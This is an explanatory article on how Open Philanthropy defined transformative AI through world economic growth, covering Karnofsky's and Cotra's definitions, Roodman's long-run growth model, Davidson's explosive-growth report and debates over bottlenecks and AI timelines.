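# Defining transformative AI by economic growth: Open Philanthropy's approach and whether it is sound

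## How a comparison with the industrial revolution became a growth rate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation about as much as farming or industry did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2016 the organisation defined the term only by this historical comparison. In 2020 one of its researchers translated the comparison into a growth rate of 20 to 30 per cent a year for the world economy.

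Economists usually measure the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Because growth compounds, a doubling time conveys a growth rate better than a percentage does. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
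| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.03 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 per cent a year.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wrote the 2016 definition to help rank causes by importance, meaning how many people each affects and how deeply. He thought it useful to start from the most extreme outcome imaginable, even an unlikely one. In American policy, such outcomes had been worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, chose a larger benchmark, the most significant developments in history, which he took to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or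 more significant than, either of those revolutions.

Since this left much to judgment, he added a detailed definition, which AI satisfies by passing any one of three tests. The science test requires AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that is then widely credited as the main driver of such a transition. The jobs test requires systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or tasks earning over half of the world's wages. The weapons and surveillance test requires a technology centred on AI to become the main driver of such a transition.

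None of the three tests in the detailed definition includes a growth rate. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky said that each revolution sped up innovation and growth, and so arguably made another more likely. Only the jobs test could be applied without a historian's judgment, because the other two refer to a transition the size of the industrial revolution and so are vague in the same way as the rough definition. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. An exception would be if AI became able to do most jobs but no transition followed, because laws or habit kept it out of them.

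He also meant the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. An AI that sped up a few important sciences might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. This breadth supported his forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because it might arrive by many routes.

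Readers kept underestimating the scale of the change Open Philanthropy had in mind, and the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was widely used for something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct the impression in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) with charts of six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. He had assembled the data for a personal project, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* World life expectancy changed by perhaps five years in all the centuries before industry and then rose by about 36. The Black Death and the two world wars appear on the charts as small disturbances compared with the changes that followed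 industrialization.

Output is one of Muehlhauser's six measures. Another, war-making capacity, is a proxy for technological power in general. The six omit happiness and social trust, which he considered fundamental to well-being, because no usable long-run data existed for them.

He added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI within a few decades, only a decent chance that developments in those decades would leave it more or less "locked in". He suggested that by 1810 the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been all but guaranteed, though most of it had yet to happen. On that reading, AI could be transformative well before economic data showed faster growth.

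### Cotra's tenfold rule

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, needed a more precise definition because she was trying to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, then estimates when developers could afford that much. Its title page describes it as a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

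Cotra started from the growth of gross world product, which was about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent after 1850. The industrial revolution therefore came with a tenfold rise in the growth rate. By analogy, transformative AI is software that causes another tenfold rise, from today's 2 to 3 per cent a year to 20 to 30 per cent. Cotra called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists considered even 6 per cent implausible this century. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, later quoted the passage in a thread under Yudkowsky's (2025) forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where it became a point of dispute.

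In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra expressed the same rule as a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of 25. That is growth of 32 per cent a year, which is slightly above her written range only because of rounding.

The growth rate in Cotra's definition is the one that would follow if people used the software wherever it was profitable. Suppose a company trains a model that could do most office work for a tenth of a salary, but licensing rules and cautious managers keep it out of most offices, and GWP keeps growing at 3 per cent. By Cotra's definition, transformative AI has still arrived, provided that full use would have brought the faster growth. The definition therefore measures AI's capability by the growth it could produce.

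Cotra's condition about profitable use is easy to lose. She later wrote that if transformative AI came in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. Four years of growth at 20 per cent do multiply output by 2.07, but actual output would follow that path only if adoption were almost immediate. A year later her colleague Tom Davidson restated her definition in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, without mentioning profitable use. His own threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 per cent. Under Davidson's wording, economic statistics would show whether transformative AI had arrived, but under Cotra's nobody can observe its arrival directly, because it depends on what would happen if the software were fully used.

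Her forecast is even less direct. She told Filan that she used the date when the training computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Other ingredients, such as data, might still be missing then, or specialised systems might together have had the same effect sooner.

### How well the conversion holds up

Cotra's rule multiplies today's growth rate rather than adding to it. On her figures, the industrial revolution raised growth by 0.9 percentage points. Adding that to today's 3 per cent gives 3.9 per cent, which shortens the doubling time from 23 years to 18. That would be excellent for the world economy, but hardly a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A better argument for multiplying is that it preserves what was so striking about the industrial revolution, the fall in the doubling time from about seven centuries to a single lifetime. It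 also fits both ways Cotra described transformative AI's place in history in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*: as a switch to a new mode of growth, like the earlier switches to farming and industry, or as one more step in a long acceleration, the view behind David Roodman's projection from 12,000 years of data.

A ratio of growth rates depends heavily on its smallest and least certain term, which here is growth before 1700. If that growth was 0.05 per cent, the industrial revolution was a twentyfold change, and transformative AI would have to bring growth of 40 to 60 per cent. If it was 0.2 per cent, growth of 10 to 15 per cent would be enough. Measured in percentage points, the industrial revolution's increase in growth is nearly the same either way. The early figures are also rough, because Coefficient Giving's *Modeling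 the Human Trajectory*, an essay by Roodman, relies for the distant past on population estimates that their compilers admitted were hypothetical.

The closing date matters as much. Cotra ended her comparison soon after 1850, but growth kept rising, and today's 2 to 3 per cent is 20 to 30 times her pre-1700 rate. In the estimates that Muehlhauser used, world output per person was about $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000 (in 1990 international dollars), so nearly all of the steep rise in his charts came after her cut-off. Someone who attributed the whole rise in growth to industry would need AI to bring growth of 40 to 90 per cent to match it. "Tenfold" is a reasonable round number, but the range of 20 to 30 per cent looks more exact than its derivation allows.

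The pace is harder to justify. During the industrial revolution, growth took about 150 years to rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If AI raised it from 3 to 30 per cent over the same span, the change would match that one in both size and speed, and growth would be about 6.5 per cent after fifty years. Cotra's version, in which output doubles within four years, is far more abrupt than the industrial revolution.

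Two considerations narrow the gap. The first is that calendar years may be the wrong measure of a transition's length. If growth climbed smoothly from 0.1 to 1 per cent between 1700 and 1850, world output rose by about 80 per cent. An economy whose growth climbs smoothly from 3 to 30 per cent adds the same 80 per cent in about five years, because its growth rate is thirty times higher at every stage. Measured by output, a five-year transition now is as long as a 150-year one was then. This persuades only someone who thinks output is the right measure, since elections, schooling, human lives and much construction still run on calendar time.

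The other consideration is Cotra's condition that AI is used wherever it is profitable. Much of the long industrial transition consisted of machines spreading from one trade and country to the next, and her condition removes that delay. She is comparing AI at full use with steam power that was still spreading. Muehlhauser treats the same delay differently in a footnote, dating the revolution to the moment when its effects became inevitable, however slowly they arrived. A technology could meet his standard in 2030 and bring growth of only 5 per cent in 2050. Such a technology would meet Cotra's standard only if something other than the technology itself was holding growth back.

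The conversion to a growth rate leaves out the weapons and surveillance test altogether. Suppose that cheap automated surveillance let a government detect every dissident, and that no such government ever fell again. This could be as lasting a change as any in Muehlhauser's charts, and it could qualify under Karnofsky's detailed definition, though he thought that would depend on how things played out. Yet it need not add anything to GWP. A growth rate partly captures the science test, since a technology such as very cheap energy would raise output. But new ways of altering the human brain or redesigning institutions, both on Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments, might change the world mainly in ways that prices don't reflect. Karnofsky later favoured a milestone that doesn't depend on a growth rate, which he named PASTA in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.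 It is AI able to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

When Filan suggested that defining transformative AI by its impact didn't specify what the program would do, Cotra agreed that the definition lacked concreteness. She defended it as a way to point at what mattered without debating whether a machine could have feelings.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone took the opposite course and divided the concept into three levels. They compared four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous; even those that cite the industrial revolution leave it unclear what a comparable change would be. They proposed that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available.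 The three levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it is a general rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI changes the measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

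Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's labels differ from Open Philanthropy's, whose transformative AI corresponds to their radical level. They place surveillance and autonomous weapons on the narrow level, below a productivity boom. That ranking is doubtful, and they granted that surveillance might lead to robust authoritarianism and so have much wider effects than they had allowed. They also put no figure on "extreme", so two people could accept the framework and still disagree about whether a given decade had met the standard, a problem that Cotra's number avoids.

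### The argument over her timelines

In a December 2025 dispute over AI timelines, what would count as a failed forecast depended on the definition chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of AI catastrophe for decades, accused Open Philanthropy and the surrounding effective altruism movement of holding bad AI timelines and letting them control funding. His main example was Cotra's report, which he summarised as giving a median of 30 years to AGI. He recalled staff telling him that, despite the disclaimer on its title page, the report was representative of the outlook behind grant decisions.

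Some replies disputed the history. The philosopher Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave their median dates for AGI. The middle date was 2034. A commenter called titotal objected that nobody could yet call the timelines bad, since the event had not happened. Barnett replied that, by Cotra's definition, the forecast was for software able to raise world growth to 20 or 30 per cent, and that a median of about 2050 for that was still reasonable and had not been falsified. His own median was around 2045.

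He was right that a median forecast of 2050 cannot be proved wrong in 2025. But Yudkowsky's AGI and Cotra's transformative AI are closer than his reply implies. Cotra had told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be more than enough to count as transformative if it existed today. Anyone who agrees should expect competitively priced AGI to meet her definition as soon as it arrives, because the definition assumes that every firm that could profit from the technology uses it. Someone who expects the two dates to be far apart has to believe that such AGI would fall short of 20 per cent growth even with that much use.

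In August 2022 Cotra revised her first forecast, moving her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reasons included the surprising speed of AI progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative, so some of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting.

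The 2020 report underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, a mistake unrelated to its definition of transformative AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but that algorithms had improved by about 200 per cent a year, while she had assumed about 30 per cent. In her model, better algorithms reduce the computation that a transformative system needs, so correcting this input brings her date forward whatever growth rate the system must be able to produce.

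## What 12,000 years of growth data can and cannot show

Under Cotra's tenfold rule, AI is transformative if it accelerates growth as much as the industrial revolution did. David Roodman, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, asked whether the industrial revolution was part of a much longer acceleration. In 2020 he fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When he extended the fitted curve, it reached infinite output in about 2047.

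Nobody, including Roodman, expects output to become infinite. But a curve that follows 12,000 years of history and then passes 30 per cent growth around 2040 seems to independently support defining transformative AI by a similar number. How much support it gives depends on very rough figures for the ancient world and on recent decades, when growth has fallen well short of the curve.

### How Roodman built the series

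The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took to be bare subsistence. For later dates, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) combines published population estimates with Maddison's figures for income per person in the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person in his series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

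An error of that size hardly matters. More importantly, the method makes the series nearly a population series before 1500, because income per person stays between $400 and $566 while population grows about a hundredfold.

Roodman still preferred output to population because he thought it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. When he ran the same model on population alone, the median date of the explosion moved from 2047 to 2175. Since the two series are so alike before 1500, most of that gap must come from the modern period, when birth rates fell and output kept rising.

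### Why the curve reaches infinity

Under ordinary exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. Roodman's curve lets the rate rise with output. If *Y* is output and *t* is time, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where *a* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing by *Y* gives a growth rate of aY^B. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

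To solve the equation, take the quantity Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is −aB, a constant, so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date *T*. Hence Y^(−B) = aB(T − t), and

Y = [aB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

growth rate = 1 / [B(T − t)]

As *t* approaches *T*, both output and its growth rate become infinite. This happens for any *B* above zero.

Two points on the fitted line, which Roodman published in his essay for Coefficient Giving, are enough to calculate its growth rates. Output on the line is $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. The second figure is 61.4 times the first, so 1/*B* is the base-10 logarithm of 61.4, or about 1.79. The dates below follow from that number, though Roodman's paper does not list them.

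| Growth rate on the line | Years before 2047 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,790 | about 260 CE |
| 1% | 179 | 1868 |
| 3% | 60 | 1987 |
| 6.4% | 28 | 2019 |
| 10% | 18 | 2029 |
| 30% | 6 | 2041 |

Each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. A problem also visible in the table is that the world economy grew by about 3 per cent in 2019, less than half the rate on the line.

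Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was evidently a joke, but the curve fitted the estimates well. With the constants given in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), such a curve gives a population of 3.3 billion in 1960, when the actual figure was about 3 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and then fell by half, so the population in 2026 is only a little over 8 billion.

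### Adding chance

Plagues, wars and inventions push real economies off any smooth curve. Roodman hoped that allowing for them would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable. His full equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Here sY^(1+B) is the power law again, with *s* reflecting how much output people reinvest. The term δY covers steady losses, such as forgotten skills and worn-out tools. The rest of the equation adds shocks, where *dW* is one step of a random walk and *σ* sets the size of the steps. A shock to output affects all later growth, so an early invention can bring the takeoff forward by centuries. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warned that it might misstate how random history has been.

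He then searched for the parameter values that made each figure in the series most probable, given the one before it. His preferred estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulated histories starting from 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The real series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations.

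Even with random variation included, the model still forecast an explosion. Starting from output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability of no explosion ever was about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first reach 30 per cent a year, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065.

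The median date for the explosion is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman divided the earliest value by 2.7 and reduced later ones by less, the median moved to 2050. Raising them in the same way gave 2043. Other choices had larger effects. When he extended the series back to a million years BCE and used annual data after 1950, the median became 2060, and the modelled chance that humanity would never take off was 98 per cent. When he applied the model to income per person instead of total output, the typical explosion came before 6600 BCE.

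### Where the model fails

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1700, simulating forward to 1820 and comparing the results with actual output. The actual figure, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included earlier industrial growth. Since 1990, four observations in a row have been well below the median. If the equation were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. The clusters suggest that industrial growth departed from the earlier pattern, and that something has since held growth back.

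The recent shortfall matters more for forecasting. Roodman's model put the median date of the explosion at 2031 when the data ended in 2000, and at 2047 when the data ended in 2019. The explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The version of the paper that Roodman posted on a public preprint server in May 2026 still used data ending in 2019 and gave the same median of 2047. On his fitted line, output in 2026 should be 67 per cent higher than in 2019. Growth of 2 to 3 per cent a year would have raised it by only 15 to 23 per cent, so a new estimate would probably push the date later again.

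Davidson traced the problem to the fact that the model calculates growth from the level of output alone and ignores how fast the economy has lately been growing. Because output in 2019 was so large, the median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 per cent. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises by a factor of about 3.5, so starting at 7 per cent instead of 2 skips the nearly two doublings that would take the longest.

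Davidson's correction starts the model from actual growth and lets it accelerate from there. Starting from 3.5 per cent, the average for the world economy over the previous two decades, he found that growth would reach 30 per cent in about 2075. Starting from 2 per cent, the recent pace of the richest economies, it would take until 2110 or later. He did not claim that the corrected versions were better, since the recent past may have been unusually slow. But they show that the forecast of an explosion by mid-century comes largely from assuming that growth is already much faster than it is.

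One critic, commenting on a forum post that reproduced Vox's summary, argued that the result needed little explanation because models of early growth normally stop working at some point. He said Roodman had improved the statistics of a simple model without learning anything new about the future. This is a fair objection to treating 2047 as a forecast, but it is too dismissive of the work as a whole, because the tests against hidden data measured how badly the simple model fails and in which direction.

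### Long acceleration or a single step

A more basic objection is that there may be no 12,000-year trend to extend. Michael Kremer claimed in 1993, using population figures, that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all went back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data that economists had not previously used did not clearly show the pattern. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thought a one-off change explained that at least as well as a long acceleration did.

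Garfinkel worried that the shape of the ancient data might be wrong. Roodman's own checks had left much of that shape intact, because they scaled the ancient figures up or down together. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in a long reply, conceded that a 50 per cent error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent speed-up between antiquity and 1500. He still thought continuous acceleration more likely. The usual alternative, three eras of steady growth, needs more parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly, even though the data are best there.

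In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1. An explosion requires only that *B* be greater than zero. Roodman was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts, and thought the bursts might all be in the past. He also pointed out that a history of bursts need not lead to a less dramatic forecast. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had modelled history as a succession of growth eras, each much faster than the last, and concluded that the economy might double in days or weeks during the next era.

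Kremer also used evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the human population into groups that had almost no contact for some 10,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest groups should have advanced furthest, and by 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. This ranking fits the theory, but it consists of only five cases, and the larger land masses also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. It is better evidence for a link between population and invention than for any particular value of *B*.

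Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously withstands most of these objections. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he noted that growth has risen greatly even over the past 300 years, for which the data are far better. He argued that someone who distrusts every theory of why growth rose should be slow to rule out another rise after only 120 years of steady growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. This evidence is enough to treat 30 per cent growth as possible, but not to predict when it would happen.

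### What the infinities mean

Roodman sees an infinity as a sign that a model has gone beyond the conditions in which it works, and that something it leaves out has become important. He therefore did not read his result as a forecast. His equation leaves out delay, for example, by treating every innovation as spreading around the world instantly. A version that moves in finite steps produces enormous numbers but never infinite ones.

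Roodman also added natural resources that growth could use up. His simulated economy then took off about a thousand years earlier, exhausted the resources and collapsed to nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people change their behaviour when resources run short and his simulated economy could not. But the same feedback had produced both the boom and the crash, and he concluded that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could swing sharply up or down. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had reached a related conclusion from population and financial data. They dated their singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, interpreted it as a change of regime, and suggested that the slowdown in population growth since 1970 meant the change had already begun.

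For defining transformative AI, this history is useful mainly as a precedent for faster growth. Growth of 3 per cent a year would have seemed absurd in 1700, so the absence of 30 per cent growth so far is weak evidence that it can't happen. But the data include nothing about AI. The curve reaches 30 per cent whether or not anyone builds a capable machine, and Roodman had other reasons for naming AI as the most likely cause of a new growth explosion. The curve also assumes that higher output still leads to more people and so to more ideas, which stopped being true when birth rates fell. AI might restore that feedback, but, as Davidson noted, the curve can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

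The curve also fits awkwardly with the comparison behind the definition, because Cotra's rule treats the industrial revolution as a distinct event that AI could match. On Roodman's curve, growth took sixteen centuries, not 150 years, to rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the industrial revolution is a small deviation from a steady rise. If Garfinkel is right, the industrial revolution was a distinct event that AI can be compared with, but there is no long-run trend towards 30 per cent growth. Hanson's succession of eras allows for both a distinct industrial revolution and a faster one to come, but it extrapolates from only two or three past transitions.

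## Why AI might produce 30 per cent growth, and what could prevent it

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy offered a reason to expect 30 per cent growth from AI in particular, which Roodman's projection did not. Davidson wrote it to check Cotra's forecast, which then gave transformative AI a probability of about 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100, because he thought these figures were high for an extraordinary claim. He reasoned that if economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100, that would rule out explosive growth "and so rule out TAI being developed this century", but he found no such reasons.

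The inference marked by "and so" is valid only under Davidson's wording of the definition, which requires AI to bring about the faster growth. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition or Cotra's own wording, AI could be transformative while growth stayed at 3 per cent, so a convincing forecast of slow growth would not have ruled out transformative AI in either sense.

### The loop between ideas and workers

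Davidson's explanation of long-run growth depends on accumulable inputs, which increase when output increases. For most of history, labour was one of them. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. In a plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson supposed that every 100 new ideas allowed the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to think of the first 100. After doubling, it might need 1,000 years for the next 100, and after doubling again, only 300.

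In this argument, growth speeds up because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a country builds and staffs a second copy of every factory, output doubles using the same designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

Around 1880, birth rates in the richer countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. Extra output now made people richer instead of increasing the population, which broke the loop. Income per person in the most advanced economies has since grown by about 2 per cent a year, but keeping that rate steady took an exponentially growing number of researchers. Davidson thought growth would probably slow this century, as population growth slows, unless AI prevented the slowdown.

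Growth may have stopped accelerating because of changes in birth rates, rather than because research became harder. Davidson compared the two explanations in several growth models. Growth accelerated when labour increased with output, even if new ideas became much harder to find, but it was steady across a wide range of assumptions about research when labour grew independently of output. This supports the birth-rate explanation, though only for someone who already trusts models of this type.

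AI workers would restore the loop, because a company can buy more of them with its profits. Davidson illustrated this with laptops. The first billion extra laptops would raise the world's output, but after ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them. If firms could also build AI systems that used laptops as well as people do, there would be no shortage of users. Some of those systems could then design better computers, which could run still more AI systems.

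### How strong the loop must be

More AI researchers would not speed up growth if ideas became harder to find faster than the researchers multiplied. Appendix C of the Open Philanthropy report gives the condition for acceleration. In a simplified form, with machines able to do all work, the model is

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

dA/dt = A^φ K^β W^(1−β)

dK/dt = sY − dK

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital (including AI workers) and *W* is a fixed resource such as land. People reinvest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of capital wears out each year. The exponents α and β measure how much extra capital adds to production and to research, and φ measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. Growth accelerates if

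β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

Land is fixed, so capital can keep growing at the same rate only if technology improves. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology supports capital growth of 1/(1 − α) per cent. But ideas get harder to find, so each 1 per cent improvement also requires capital to grow by (1 − φ)/β per cent. If technology supports more capital growth than research requires, capital growth and technological growth speed each other up.

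Davidson set φ at −2, which he considered a cautious estimate, based on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' study of American research. The table applies the condition to three values of α and β. The lowest is capital's recent share of income, in an economy where people still do most of the work.

| α and β | Capital growth that 1% better technology supports | Capital growth that 1% better technology requires | Result |
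|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 7.5% | No acceleration |
| 0.75 | 4% | 4% | Tipping point |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.3% | Acceleration |

Full automation passes the test comfortably, even with land as a constraint. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), from the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar result with slightly different equations. In its model, growth accelerates as long as the exponent on accumulable inputs is above about 0.68, so doubling all machines and AI workers would need to raise output by only about 60 per cent.

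### Why full automation is not enough by itself

The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not how fast the economy is growing when automation is complete. A simpler case gives a rough idea of that starting rate. If machines can do everything and land is no constraint, then Y = AK, where *A* is now the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and the economy grows at the rate sA − d.

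An economy whose capital is worth three years of output has an *A*, or annual output per unit of capital, of 1/3. If it reinvests 25 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, it grows by 3.3 per cent a year, about as fast as the world economy does now. At the same rate of reinvestment, growth of 30 per cent would require *A* to be 1.4, or 4.2 times as high. Saving more would not be enough, because with *A* at 1/3 the economy would grow by only 28 per cent even if it reinvested everything and consumed nothing.

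Output per dollar of capital could rise that much if technology improved quickly. Davidson cited a model by Robin Hanson in which computers become twice as productive every two years, and letting them take over all labour raises growth from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year.

Growth could also rise if AI workers were cheap to build. A system that cost $15,000 and did $60,000 worth of work a year would earn back its price in three months. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that AI workers could produce 30 per cent growth without technological progress if each cost no more than about $21,000 and the economy reinvested 25 per cent of its output. They estimated the actual cost at $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, the cost at those prices is $150,000, well above the limit. The estimate also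 leaves out the cost of robot bodies, though computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson's main conclusion was that explosive growth has a more than 10 per cent chance of happening this century. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30 per cent, and the chance of explosive growth following if it did at more than one third.

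Those figures are minimums. In Appendix G of the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent. He defined this as output per person growing by over 30 per cent a year for more than ten years. He gave a 45 per cent chance that AI able to do any remote job would exist by 2080, which left two decades for growth to build up. He then gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 per cent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying these two chances gives 60 per cent, and 45 per cent of 60 per cent is 27 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu's review describes the 30 per cent as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson's conditional figure was 60 per cent.

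He warned that on another day he might have put the overall estimate at 15 per cent or 60 per cent. The estimate is also partly circular, because the 45 per cent was based mostly on Cotra's framework, the source of the forecast he was checking. The other input, 60 per cent, is the report's independent contribution. Its weakest part is the chance of a bottleneck, which he said he had researched very little.

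Economists were far more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson considered the most thorough, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 6 per cent a year on average until 2100. However, seventy years of 2 per cent growth followed by ten years of 30 per cent would average only about 5 per cent a year, so the survey is weaker evidence against a late burst of growth than it appears. The survey also did not mention AI or include questions about extreme outcomes.

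### Bottlenecks

Davidson illustrates a bottleneck with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person still has to put them together, that person's speed limits how many sandwiches can be made.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Ben Jones argued that the sectors that improve slowly hold back growth in the whole economy, and he considered 30 per cent growth very unlikely. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such feats now add little to GDP because they made corn so cheap that farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30 per cent a year without speeding up economic growth. Spending moves towards whatever remains slow and expensive, such as repairing windows or treating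 broken limbs, which economists call the Baumol effect.

How tightly a bottleneck binds depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity σ is below 1, every task is essential. If a fraction *f* of tasks, weighted by their initial importance, doesn't improve at all while the rest become unlimited, output can rise at most by a factor of

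(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

The growth rates in brackets show what happens if output reaches that limit in ten years.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks not improved | A tenth of tasks not improved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times (4% a year) | 3.9 times (14% a year) |
| 0.5 | 2 times (7% a year) | 10 times (26% a year) |
| 0.67 | 4 times (15% a year) | 100 times (58% a year) |

Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much income would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated a rise of only 50 per cent, which implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.37. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds and got a fourfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these are for substitution between capital and labour in general, and tasks may be harder to substitute for one another.

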